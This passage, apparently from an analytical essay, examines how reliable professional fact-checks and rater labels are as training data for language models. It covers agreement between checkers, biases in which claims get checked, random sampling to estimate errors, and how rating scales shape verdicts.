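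| Timing | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack: "Unproven" on 9 April 2021, "False" on 12 April |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "Mostly True" on Snopes, "Mostly False" on PolitiFact |

In the one case where Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other, they disagreed about what the claim meant. Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely.

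Their explanations are convincing for most of the differences, but they checked only the pairs whose ratings differed. In 57 of those pairs, the program had matched two different claims. It presumably made the same mistake in some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings, since two unrelated claims can easily both be false. When the researchers tested the program on Lim's hand-labelled data, 75% of the matches it reported were real. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches, including about 130 with identical ratings. Removing all the mismatches would leave 391 identical ratings in 562 pairs, which is again about 70%. This estimate is rough, because the program may have done better or worse on Snopes, but it suggests that removing mismatches from both the identical and the differing pairs might not raise the raw agreement at all.

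### Whether a developer gets the adjusted labels

For a developer who trains a model on published ratings, the 70% agreement rate matters more than the single contradiction. The simplest way to raise agreement is to merge ratings into broader groups. When Lee and colleagues counted "True" and "Mostly True" as real and "False" and "Mostly False" as fake, agreement rose only from 69.6% to 74.2%, leaving 193 of the 228 differences.

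Two people read all 228 pairs to decide whether the claims matched. One of them then worked out why the ratings differed in the remaining 171, the first author grouped the reasons, and every author reviewed every case until they all agreed. They could do this because they had the articles. A training file with only claims and ratings would not include details like the office budgets, which explained why a claim was rated "Mostly False" rather than "False".

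Some disagreements are easier to resolve than others. Someone who knows both rating systems can write a rule that treats "Miscaptioned" as compatible with "False". Dates would help with the 13 differences in timing, since a developer could keep the later verdict. No such rule can settle the 59 differences in focus, because the organisations weighed different things and neither made a mistake. A developer who gives partial credit for "Mostly False" would slightly reward a model for repeating the claim about congressional pay if the label came from PolitiFact, but not if it came from Snopes.

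Large collections of fact-checks mostly leave their users to reconcile the different ratings. When Ryan described the Duke Reporters' Lab's Fact-Check Insights in 2024, it held more than 240,000 claims, mainly as the organisations had submitted them. Some researchers planned to use it to test language models. Other datasets simplify the ratings. Altuncu and colleagues list one that reduces the verdicts of eight organisations to true, false and partly true, and another that reduces those of 14 to real and fake. Where several organisations have checked the same claim, the usual method is a majority vote, which assumes that all of them are equally credible and thorough.

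Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claim, so a vote among them is rarely possible. The dataset that Altuncu and colleagues built has 118,112 claims from 39 organisations, and only 7,327 of them, about 6%, overlap with a claim that another organisation checked. The other 94% have one published verdict each, and their labels look certain because there is no second verdict to compare them with.

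*VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for automated fact-checking, used several AI models to read each fact-check and replace its rating with separate judgments about whether an image or video is authentic, whether the claim presents it in the right context, whether the claim itself is true, and whether missing context makes it misleading. This would resolve most conflicts between ratings such as "Miscaptioned" and "False". The researchers dropped 318 claims (0.9%) because the models' scores were too far apart, and kept about 36,000. But the models agreed only about what each fact-checker had concluded, which is not evidence that the fact-checker was right. The method also cannot recover a concern that the fact-checker never raised.

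### Agreement in a database of falsehoods

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, measured agreement on both falsity and severity. They took 513 statements from Trump's presidency that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, and found about 77% of them in a *Washington Post* database of 30,573 false or misleading statements. Deciding whether two entries were about the same statement took judgment, and the two researchers who did the matching agreed on 92.8% of cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80.

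Across 109 statements rated by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.45, so one organisation's rating accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. The two agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings for "Half True" statements looked close to random. When Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the *Post* gave him four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated the claim half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State. The correlation may be weak partly because both organisations had already found fault with every statement in the sample, and correlations usually shrink when one end of a scale is missing.

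Markowitz and colleagues report that the fact-checkers agreed almost completely on whether statements were false at all. However, the *Post*'s database contained only statements that its staff had judged false or misleading, and the researchers counted PolitiFact's "Half True" as partly deceptive too. Every match in their main comparison was therefore an agreement by definition.

The researchers did look for conflicts elsewhere. PolitiFact had rated 64 of Trump's statements "True" or "Mostly True", and when they searched the *Post*'s database for the same wording, they found one of them. The *Post* may have judged the other 63 true, never checked them, or recorded them in different words. The researchers also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random, of which Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21. They found no conflict in these 29 comparisons, but only three involved a statement that PolitiFact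 had rated "True" or "Mostly True".

There is therefore much better evidence that professionals agree about falsehoods than that they agree about truths. This is a problem for training, because the reward has to be based on identifying correct answers as well as wrong ones. The imbalance is found across the field, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 8.0% of the 118,112 claims in the dataset were rated true.

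When 92% of ratings fall in one category and 8% in the other, raters would agree 85% of the time by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). At that mix, 95% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, and 98% to about 0.86. The advertisements Amazeen studied may have had a different mix, so these are not her kappas.

### Single claims from AI answers

Political statements are often slippery on purpose, so fact-checkers might agree more about the plainer sentences that language models write. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts check answers about politics and current events from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models, and removed several causes of disagreement in advance. An AI system split each answer into single checkable claims. The raters were subject specialists with fact-checking experience, and they could search for evidence. They knew the date of each answer, so that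 later events would not count against it. They chose between two verdicts, with instructions to use "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases.

The last instruction should make agreement easier, because two experts who are unsure about a claim for different reasons will both mark it true. But it also means that "true" covers both claims that the evidence supports and claims that it leaves open, so a model rewarded for that label would also be rewarded for claims that nobody could verify.

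Wilde and colleagues also had experts judge the sources that the answers cited. Their agreement on the type of source, such as scholarly or journalistic, rose from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines, and other experts reached 0.83 on a new set of sources. Agreement on whether a state controlled the outlet fell from 0.93 on the first set to 0.69 among the new experts, although the samples were small enough that chance could explain part of the fall. Experts who agree that a source is scholarly, however, may still disagree about whether it supports a claim.

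The experts in Wilde and colleagues' study first gave their verdicts alone, and a more senior expert then settled the disagreements to produce the gold label. A published fact-check, by contrast, is usually the work of a team. A fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said that colleagues review one another's work and decide on verdicts together, partly to limit individual bias. A comparison of PolitiFact with Snopes is therefore between verdicts that have each been through an editorial process. Developers who hire experts to work alone should expect less agreement, unless they also pay for the experts to discuss their verdicts.

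### Whether there is one fact to check

All these studies assume that each claim has a correct verdict for checkers to find. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that many political statements have none. They write that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions about events that have not happened. These habits depend on a hidden assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who assumes this will think a politician who interprets the facts differently is lying.

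Their point about several facts goes further than the practical advice to split statements up. As Nieminen and Sankari explain, Uscinski and Butler accept that a checker must sometimes combine claims to judge them in context. Suppose a speaker gives the average salaries of politicians and teachers, and both numbers are right, but the comparison is unfair. Rating each number separately would miss what the speaker implied. But someone has to decide what comparison would be fair, and in politics that is often disputed. On this view, the verdict depends on a choice of context that evidence cannot settle.

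Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn some of their examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had made the same kind of skewed selection they accused fact-checkers of making. She added that they had generalised too far and had not counted how often the faults occurred. She cited her finding of high consistency as evidence that the method works, and argued that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

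In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, his rejoinder to Amazeen, Uscinski (2015) denied that consistency among fact-checkers could show that they are right. They might agree because they all have access to the truth or because they share political biases, and the agreement would look the same either way. He also argued that Amazeen had overlooked the difference between facts that people can verify and claims about the future or the causes of social and economic events.

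Nieminen and Sankari later did the count that Amazeen had found missing. In a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks, they judged that 279 (33%) gave a single rating to a statement containing several claims. They also found 92 checks (11%) of statements that nobody could verify in practice, such as predictions and vague claims. The two groups may overlap, so at least 57% of the checks had neither fault. The researchers concluded that PolitiFact had generally done well. Uscinski and Butler had identified a common problem, but their argument does not apply to most of PolitiFact's checks.

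Lucas Graves gives a different reply in *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), based on watching fact-checkers at work. He presents their routines as a practical way of knowing things, which critics overlook when they treat political debate as too value-laden to check objectively. Nieminen and Sankari take a similar view. They accept that ratings may be partly subjective, but think a checker can still defend a rating by giving reasons and naming sources.

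This defence works better for a published article than for a training label. A reader who thinks Politico was too hard on Trump's remark about a "fine" can read Politico's reasoning and disagree. A model trained on the rating alone learns only that the statement was wrong. Some organisations avoid the problem by publishing a written verdict, of a sentence or more, that states which parts of a claim are true. Such a verdict contains more information than a rating, but someone must convert it into a number before it can be used as a reward.

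### What agreement can show about truth

Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot establish accuracy. How strongly it supports accuracy depends on whether the checkers make their mistakes independently. Suppose two checkers each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 94% of cases. If they always consult the same sources and make the same mistakes, they agree on every claim but are still right only 80% of the time.

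Real fact-checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. They prefer data from official agencies and they turn to experts, so an error in a government statistic can reach several organisations at once. They also read each other's work. When PolitiFact rated the claim about DMX's vaccination false, its article cited the check that Snopes had published three days earlier. Citing earlier work is good journalism, but it means the two verdicts were not independent. Shared political assumptions, which Uscinski suspects, would also make verdicts less independent, and none of the agreement studies can rule them out. Markowitz and colleagues found a similar gap between organisations in what they chose to check under President Biden, but they had only 11 PolitiFact statements, and choosing the same statements would not show that organisations judge them fairly.

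A better test is to check the claims again without using published fact-checks as sources. Markowitz and colleagues did this for only ten statements, all of which both PolitiFact and the *Post* had faulted. All four researchers checked every statement, and they were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. This supports the published verdicts only weakly, because anyone who guessed "false" each time would have done well.

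Disagreement allows a firmer conclusion because it limits how accurate the fact-checkers can be. Apart from the 57 pairs about different claims, PolitiFact and Snopes gave different ratings to 171 of 692 pairs, or about 25%. Their average accuracy against any single set of correct ratings could therefore be at most 88%. Once Lee and colleagues had explained all but one of the differences, the limit was close to 100%. For a developer, more careful checking would do little to close this gap, because most of the gap comes from the information lost when an organisation reduces several pages of evidence to a word or two.

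Errors that checkers share can't be corrected this way, because they produce no disagreement to investigate. But professional fact-checkers publish their sources, so if PolitiFact and Snopes both rely on a faulty statistic, an outsider can follow the links and find it. A recorded preference for one answer over another includes no sources for an outsider to check.

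## Which claims get checked

Measures of agreement and accuracy cover only claims that somebody chose to check. Most claims are never checked, because a politician can make dozens of factual statements in an interview and a chatbot can fit ten into one answer, while a fact-checker or rater has time for only a few. People choose which claims to check before researching them, so even careful checking depends partly on a quick judgment of how plausible each claim sounds.

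### How fact-checkers choose

According to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact's journalists choose statements to check by considering whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, seems misleading or sounds wrong, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. A false statement that sounds right meets fewer of these criteria, because it doesn't sound wrong or make people wonder if it is true.

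According to *Our Process* (2025), FactCheck.org staff go through transcripts of talk shows, speeches and hearings, looking for factual statements they suspect are inaccurate or misleading. They then ask the speaker for evidence, and if it shows that the statement is accurate, they drop it. The published record therefore omits statements that nobody doubted, as well as those that staff doubted but found to be true. The dropped checks would make unusually useful training labels because they concern accurate claims that sound wrong.

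Fact-checkers choose claims for their importance as well as for how doubtful they seem. Full Fact (2025), a British organisation, is more likely to write about a false claim by the prime minister on national radio than one by a councillor on local radio. It also considers how much harm a claim could do and how often people repeat it. Its staff have seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, and they can correct the mistake easily because they have already done the research. Choosing claims this way is a sensible use of a small staff, but it favours familiar errors over new ones.

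*What makes a claim checkworthy?* (Nenno, 2025) interviews ten fact-checkers from six German and Austrian organisations about how they choose claims, and compares their answers with 4,959 fact-checks that four organisations published between 2019 and 2023. The fact-checkers feared that checking a falsehood too early would spread it, so they used a claim's reach to judge whether the public needed a correction. Reach clearly affected which claims they checked, partly because likes and shares are easy to count. They also considered how relevant a claim was to people's lives, but had to settle that by discussion. They checked much of the material from alternative media only if it had also appeared on social media, where they could estimate its audience.

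Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, found similar priorities in 40 interviews and 3,154 articles from eight countries. Before considering anything else, fact-checkers required that evidence could in principle settle the claim, that enough evidence was available, and that the claim had spread widely. Most of what a chatbot writes would fail the last requirement, because each answer usually has one reader. Professional fact-checks therefore cover public claims and give a model trained on them few examples of the errors people meet in private conversations.

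Software can reproduce the same preferences. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, built a tool that used AI to predict how likely a claim was to be verifiable, harmful, false and interesting to the public. The 16 professional fact-checkers who tried it could change the weight of each factor with a slider. Giving more weight to "likely false" moves claims that look wrong to the top of the list and pushes down false claims that the software rates as plausible.

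### How often the verdict is "true"

Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes articles and 10.95% of PolitiFact articles up to August 2022 rated a claim "True" or "Mostly True". The two sites rarely contradict each other about the same claim, so the gap probably comes mostly from which claims they choose to check and from the extra ratings that Snopes uses.

Neither percentage estimates how often people tell the truth. If, hypothetically, 90% of all checkable public statements would earn "True" or "Mostly True", PolitiFact's 10.95% would mean it was about 73 times as likely to publish a check of a statement that falls short of those ratings as of one that earns them. For Snopes, the ratio would be about 22.

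The wider record is even more lopsided. *Fact-check?* examined 26 organisations with at least 500 checks each, and the median organisation rated only 1.1% of claims true. Across all 39 organisations in the dataset, the share of claims rated true fell from 13% in 2015–18 to 5% in 2022–24. Some of that fall reflects new organisations joining, but the share also dropped to 7% among those already active by 2018. Wisconsin Watch is the exception, rating 73.7% of claims true. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, so it publishes the answer even when the claim is correct.

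A model that learns to predict fact-checkers' verdicts also learns how often they say "true". Suppose it finds evidence about a new claim that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model starts from even odds, it should conclude that the claim is 80% likely to be true, but if it starts from PolitiFact's 10.95% rate of "true" verdicts, it should conclude that the claim is only 33% likely to be true. The lower figure would be reasonable for a statement PolitiFact chose to check, but far too low for a sentence from an encyclopedia.

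### Which politicians get checked

Selection could also favour a political party. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of the US Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021, which gave 2,170 observations, one per member per year. Earlier work had often included only politicians whom fact-checkers had covered, so it could not show who was never checked.

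One fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and most members received none. PolitiFact checked Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont more often than all the members from 22 states combined. Vermont, West Virginia and Wisconsin together have 2.5% of the country's population, but their members received 23% of the checks.

The researchers then tested what predicted the number of checks, adjusting for party, leadership, news coverage, time in Congress, Facebook activity, and the quality of members' Facebook posts. Leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than other members. Members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more checks. Republicans received only 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference that chance could easily explain.

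This is good evidence against a large partisan gap in the number of checks, but it does not rule out a modest one. The average member received 0.38 checks a year, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.09 fewer checks a year for Republicans to 0.16 more. The data are therefore compatible with Republicans receiving more checks than Democrats by up to about 40% of the average, or fewer by up to about 25%.

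Critics who allege bias usually point to an earlier period. In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) found that PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats during Barack Obama's first term. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones "Half True" or worse. This could mean that Republicans said more false things, or that PolitiFact went looking for Republican falsehoods. Meta, which had paid outside fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, cited "too much political bias" when it moved to end the arrangement in January 2025.

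Andreottola and Louis-Sidois used game theory to ask which motives would produce these numbers. In their model, an impartial fact-checker who only wants to catch falsehoods concentrates on whichever party is more likely to lie. That party's politicians lose votes and are embarrassed when they are caught, so they become more careful, until statements from both parties are equally likely to be false. An impartial fact-checker should therefore find equal shares of falsehoods in the two parties' statements, but PolitiFact found unequal shares.

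The actual figures could reflect either a strong bias in favour of Democrats or a weak bias in favour of Republicans. In the first case, the fact-checker would value confirming Democrats' true statements as well as exposing Republicans' false ones. In the second, it would be slightly keener to catch Democrats, who would respond by lying less, leaving fewer falsehoods to find.

Both explanations assume that politicians fear fact-checks enough to change what they say. That is hard to believe of most members of Congress if PolitiFact never checks them, as Greene and colleagues found. The counts from Obama's first term are also not adjusted for politicians' prominence. The Republican presidential primaries of 2011 and 2012 put many of the party's politicians in the news, which alone would have attracted more checks. But PolitiFact says it checks the party in power more often, and Democrats held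 the White House throughout.

Neither study shows whether verdicts are fair once PolitiFact has chosen a claim. Greene and colleagues expressly leave open whether PolitiFact rates equally accurate statements differently depending on the speaker's party. The choice of statements could also be biased even if both parties were checked equally often. An outlet could check 100 statements from each party, but pick one party's blunders and the other's safest claims. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to associate the first party with falsehood, even if every verdict were correct. To test for this, researchers would have to draw statements from both parties at random, establish which were true, and compare the results with the published record.

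For developers, fact-checkers' focus on famous people is the better-established problem. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may work poorly on claims by less prominent politicians, if those politicians say different kinds of things. An AI assistant's answers about cooking, software or medicine differ even more from prominent politicians' claims.

### What people ask to have checked

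Ordinary people want a wider range of claims checked. In *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checking system. After excluding everyone who failed an attention test, they had 2,473 claims from 457 people. An AI model sorted these claims by subject and type, along with 2,500 claims from FEVER, a research dataset built from Wikipedia that developers often use to train and test automated fact-checkers.

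| Share of claims | People's requests | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Politics and government | 18.6% | 7.2% |
| Health and medicine | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Entertainment, lifestyle and miscellaneous | 16.1% | 63.2% |
| About cause and effect | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| About the future | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Impossible to verify | 21.4% | 3.1% |

The model classed 21.4% of the requests as having no factual answer because they were moral opinions, matters of taste or speculation. That share may be too high. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, and the instructions were to label a claim unverifiable in most cases where the model could not decide whether it was unverifiable or needed expert interpretation. The instructions also counted conspiracy theories without empirical support as unverifiable, although evidence can refute some of them. The contrast with FEVER is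 more reliable than the share itself because the same instructions applied to both sets.

Researchers created FEVER, so the comparison does not directly show how public demand differs from professional fact-checkers' choices. The closest figure for professionals comes from Nieminen and Sankari, who judged 11% of PolitiFact checks unverifiable. They used a different definition, but professionals try to avoid unverifiable claims, so they probably check fewer of them than the public requests.

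*Fact-check?* used a sample of posts from early 2026 in which X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether something was true. Grok gave mixed verdicts on a fifth of the posts it answered. Of the 19,042 posts it judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Grok can be wrong, but a second AI system with web search judged a sample of the same posts and agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts the second system could not resolve.

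People who doubt a claim therefore often need to hear that it is right. On Community Notes, X's crowdsourced system, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were not misleading, but X's rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear beneath it. Readers don't see these confirmations, just as they don't see FactCheck.org's checks of the accurate statements it drops.

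### How selection enters preference data

In RLHF, the choice of prompts first determines which claims get checked. If a developer collects few questions about medicine, raters will compare few answers about it, and the reward model will have to score medical answers by generalizing from other subjects. Some raters can also skip what they cannot judge, as Christiano's contractors and Google DeepMind's raters could. Skipping spares them from guessing but removes the hardest cases from the data.

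The rater then decides which claims in the answer to check. In the answer about Pauling's Nobel Prizes, a date such as 1954 looks like something that could be wrong and takes seconds to look up. A rater who confirms the date may feel that they have checked the answer and approve it, even though the error is in the innocuous-looking phrase "the first person".

Raters cannot check some of the claims in an answer. An answer may predict that interest rates will fall next year, blame a recession on a tax rise, or report that most historians now admire a certain treaty. The rater must submit a label before the prediction can be tested. Economists may disagree about the cause of the recession even after years of study. The statement about historians is factual, but testing it would require a survey that probably does not exist. Professional fact-checkers can skip such claims, but a rater comparing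 two whole answers has to judge them by plausibility alone, because they affect which answer seems better.

A developer who collects separate accuracy labels must decide how to handle claims that can't be checked. Labeling them true rewards confident speculation, while labeling them false penalizes useful forecasts and explanations. Leaving them out avoids both errors, but then training doesn't reward well-founded predictions. The developer could instead ask raters whether the answer expresses as much uncertainty as the evidence justifies, though raters would need to know the evidence.

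Checking only the suspicious sentences gives a misleading picture, even when every sentence gets a verdict. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, 10 of them false. A rater checks the 20 that look suspicious, judges them all correctly, and passes the other 80 without checking them, so any false sentences among those 80 are counted as true.

| Sentences | Number | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
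| Looked suspicious, so the rater checked them | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Looked sound, so the rater passed them | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Suppose 10 of 100 sentences contain errors, and a rater chooses 20 to check and finds six of the errors. The rater chose well, since 20 sentences picked at random would include two errors on average. But the error rate among the checked sentences is 30%, three times the true rate. If the developer instead counts all the unchecked sentences as true, the estimate is 6%, which is too low.

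Now suppose that training removes every error the rater detected, and the model writes corrected sentences instead. Four false sentences remain, all of which looked sound. If the same rater checks the same kinds of sentences again, the measured error rate will fall from 30% to zero, although the true rate has fallen only from 10% to 4%. The developer can no longer detect the remaining errors, and training may reward the model for producing more of them, since the labels mark them as true.

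### Checking at random

To find errors that look sound, someone has to check sentences that nobody suspects. The simplest method is to choose sentences at random. If the rater checks a random 20 of the 100, the expected error rate in the sample is the true rate of 10%. But the sample has about a one in ten chance of containing no errors, and it will usually contain fewer than the six found by checking suspicious sentences.

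A developer can combine the two methods. The rater checks all 20 suspicious sentences, plus 10 chosen at random from the other 80. Each of those 10 had a one in eight chance of selection, so an error among them stands for eight errors in the whole group. In general:

Estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π over the errors found

Here π is the chance that the rater would check that sentence. It is 1 for a suspicious sentence and 1/8 for any other. The 10 random checks will find half an error on average, so the average estimate is 6 + 8 × 0.5 = 10, which is correct. But any single estimate may be well off. The random checks will find no errors about 58% of the time, giving an estimate of 6, and one error about 35% of the time, giving an estimate of 14.

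Larger samples solve this problem but take longer to check. With 10,000 sentences in the same proportions, 2,000 would look suspicious and 8,000 would look sound. Checking a random 1,000 of the 8,000 would usually give an estimated error rate between 9% and 11%. At the 25 sentences an hour that Google DeepMind's raters managed, the suspicious sentences would take 80 hours and the random ones another 40. Checking all 8,000 would take 320 hours.

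Those 40 hours give a good measurement but remove few errors. The random checks would find about 50 of the 400 false sentences that looked sound, leaving about 350. The developer can give each randomly checked sentence eight times the usual weight in training, so that the reward model learns from the right mix of sentences. This helps if plausible errors have something in common that the reward model can detect. But it makes the labels noisier, because a checker's mistake on one of these sentences also counts eight times.

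Recording whether anyone checked a sentence would take almost no effort. Raters could then label a sentence "true" only if they had found supporting evidence, and "unchecked" if they had accepted it without checking. The developer could leave unchecked sentences out of the accuracy reward or give them less weight. Some sentences would still need to be checked at random, because otherwise the accuracy reward would come only from sentences that looked suspicious.

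Some sentences can have a higher chance of being checked than others. An incorrect drug dose matters more than a wrong film release date, so a developer could check half of all medical sentences and 2% of those about films, then weight the results to account for the different rates. The method requires only that every sentence has some chance of being checked and that the developer knows that chance.

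Published fact-checks do not meet that condition. Nobody knows the chance that PolitiFact would check a particular remark, and for an obscure member of Congress it may be close to zero. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers add a random sample of members, balanced by state and seniority, and publish which statements they considered and why they judged them checkable. Someone would still have to choose which of a member's statements to check, unless the outlet drew those at random too. Journalists would also spend part of their time confirming dull, accurate remarks by little-known politicians, leaving less time to check falsehoods that are already spreading.

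## How the rating scale shapes the verdict

After choosing and checking a claim, fact-checkers still have to turn their findings into a rating. Most use an ordered scale that runs from true to false. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs* cites a count in which 70% of 188 organisations used ratings. A checker who uses such a scale is usually answering several questions with one rating: whether the claim is false, how far off it is, whether it would mislead people, and how much the speaker is to blame. Two checkers can agree on all four answers and still choose different ratings because they weigh the answers differently.

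### What the outlets' levels mean

In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) defines the six rating levels used by the site he founded. The Washington Post's *About The Fact Checker* defines the Pinocchios and compares one, two and three Pinocchios to "mostly true", "half true" and "mostly false". The other pairings in the table are approximate.

| PolitiFact | Meaning | *Washington Post* | Meaning |
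|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark | Wholly true, and usually a surprise |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification | One Pinocchio | Omissions and exaggerations, but no outright falsehood |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but leaves out important details or context | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps with some factual error |
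| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error, or technically correct but very misleading |
| False | Not accurate | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

"False" and "Pants on Fire" both mean that a statement is inaccurate, but "Pants on Fire" also means that it is ridiculous. In PBS's *The Year of Lies*, PolitiFact's Katie Sanders explains that one claim was rated "Pants on Fire" because it was ridiculous as well as wrong, since it contradicted all the available evidence. How ridiculous a falsehood sounds depends partly on what the audience already knows. A small mistake about a famous date can sound absurd, while a figure for zinc exports that is ten times too high may not. A developer who penalised "Pants on Fire" more heavily than "False" would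 therefore punish a model most for the falsehoods that people are least likely to believe.

The *Post* also took the speaker's conduct into account, so the same sentence could get different ratings on different days even though its truth had not changed. It judged prepared texts more harshly than live interviews, and made allowances for politicians who admitted a mistake. According to Ballotpedia's *The Washington Post Fact Checker*, repeating a claim the column had already debunked could earn a higher rating. In 2018 the *Post* added the Bottomless Pinocchio. Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018) gives the threshold as at least 20 repetitions of a claim that had originally received three or four Pinocchios.

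Checkers also disagree about how large an error has to be before it matters. The Reynolds Journalism Institute reports that PolitiFact's Washington staff were leaning towards "Mostly False" for a claim by Donald Trump about polling numbers until an editor in Florida argued that the number was wrong but not "ludicrously wrong". PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly True", a level it defines as accurate. Glenn Kessler of the *Post* recalled nearly giving Trump one Pinocchio before he thought to compare him with Barack Obama, who he realised would have received two more for the same statement.

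PolitiFact's scale has changed over time, so pooling ratings from different years mixes slightly different scales. In 2011 PolitiFact renamed "Barely True" as "Mostly False" because readers complained that the old name put too much emphasis on "true", but it kept the definition almost the same. *A change in the meter* (Adair, 2011) reports that the rating had made up 13% of the national site's verdicts. The definition of "Half True" also changed. Adair at first described such statements as accurate but incomplete, while the later wording is "partially accurate".

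PolitiFact's founder has come to accept critics' point that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but he defends the practice as a service to readers who will not read a thousand words (Duke Reporters' Lab, *PolitiFact at 15*, 2022).

### Three scales for the same statements

If much of the trouble comes from having too many or too few levels, a different scale should produce better labels. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 180 statements by politicians. Of these, 120 came from PolitiFact, 20 for each of its six levels, and 60 came from the Australian broadcaster ABC's fact-checking unit, 20 for each of three levels: negative, in-between and positive.

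About 600 American crowdworkers rated the statements on one of three scales. One had ABC's three levels, one had six levels like PolitiFact's, and one was a slider from 0 to 100. Ten people rated each statement on each scale, which gave 5,400 ratings. The researchers renamed one of the six levels from "Pants on Fire" to "Lie" because they thought it clearer. The change also replaced ridicule with an accusation that the speaker knew the statement was false.

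For every statement, workers had to cite a web page supporting their verdict. Their custom search engine excluded all PolitiFact and ABC pages so that they couldn't copy the answer. FactCheck.org was still available and was among the more popular sources, so some workers may have found another professional's verdict on the same claim. A task of 11 statements, including two obvious attention checks, paid $1.50. The researchers aimed for at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which implies about 12 minutes for the task, or roughly a minute per statement.

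Individual workers barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance, ranged from 0.066 to 0.131 across the three scales and two sets of statements. But when the researchers averaged the ten ratings for each statement, the averages tended to rise with the experts' ratings, in much the same way on all three scales.

Average crowd ratings did not differ significantly between any two neighbouring levels of PolitiFact's expert scale. Workers had particular trouble separating "False" from "Pants on Fire", which is what one would expect if those levels differ more in how ridiculous a claim is than in how accurate it is. When the researchers merged the six levels into two groups of three, the crowd's averages for the two groups differed significantly on every rating scale. Roitero and colleagues conclude that a crowd can tell true statements from false ones with good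 accuracy, but does less well with those in between.

Merging also made the test easier. Each merged group had 60 statements instead of 20, and the groups were on average three levels apart instead of one. The conclusion also rests on differences between group averages, not on how many statements the crowd got right. It supports using crowd averages to sort claims roughly, but gives little reason to trust the label on any single claim.

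A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, helps to explain how an average can be useful when individual ratings are so noisy:

Reliability of an average = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

Here n is the number of raters, and α is roughly the correlation between any two of them. With ten raters and the α values above, the formula gives a reliability between 0.41 and 0.60, so the averages from two separate groups of ten using the same scale should correlate at about that level. Roitero and colleagues found similar correlations between *different* scales, at 0.55 to 0.6 for PolitiFact's statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for ABC's. They took these low figures to mean that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but ten noisy raters would produce much the same figures even if the scale had no effect. With an α of 0.1, using fifty raters would raise reliability to about 0.85, a far bigger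 improvement than any change of scale achieved in this experiment, though it would not remove errors that the raters share.

The scale did affect how well people coped with the task. Of the people who started the task with the slider, 25% completed it and 22% failed the quality checks, compared with 35% and 12% for the three-level scale. Many of those who finished did not use the slider's extra precision. Multiples of ten made up 35% of the slider ratings, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

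### Why ordered levels are not numbers

Researchers must turn ratings into numbers before averaging them. Roitero and colleagues numbered PolitiFact's levels from 0 for "Pants on Fire" to 5 for "True". This treats the step from "Pants on Fire" to "False" as equal to the step from "Mostly False" to "Half True", although the definitions don't establish that. The levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them.

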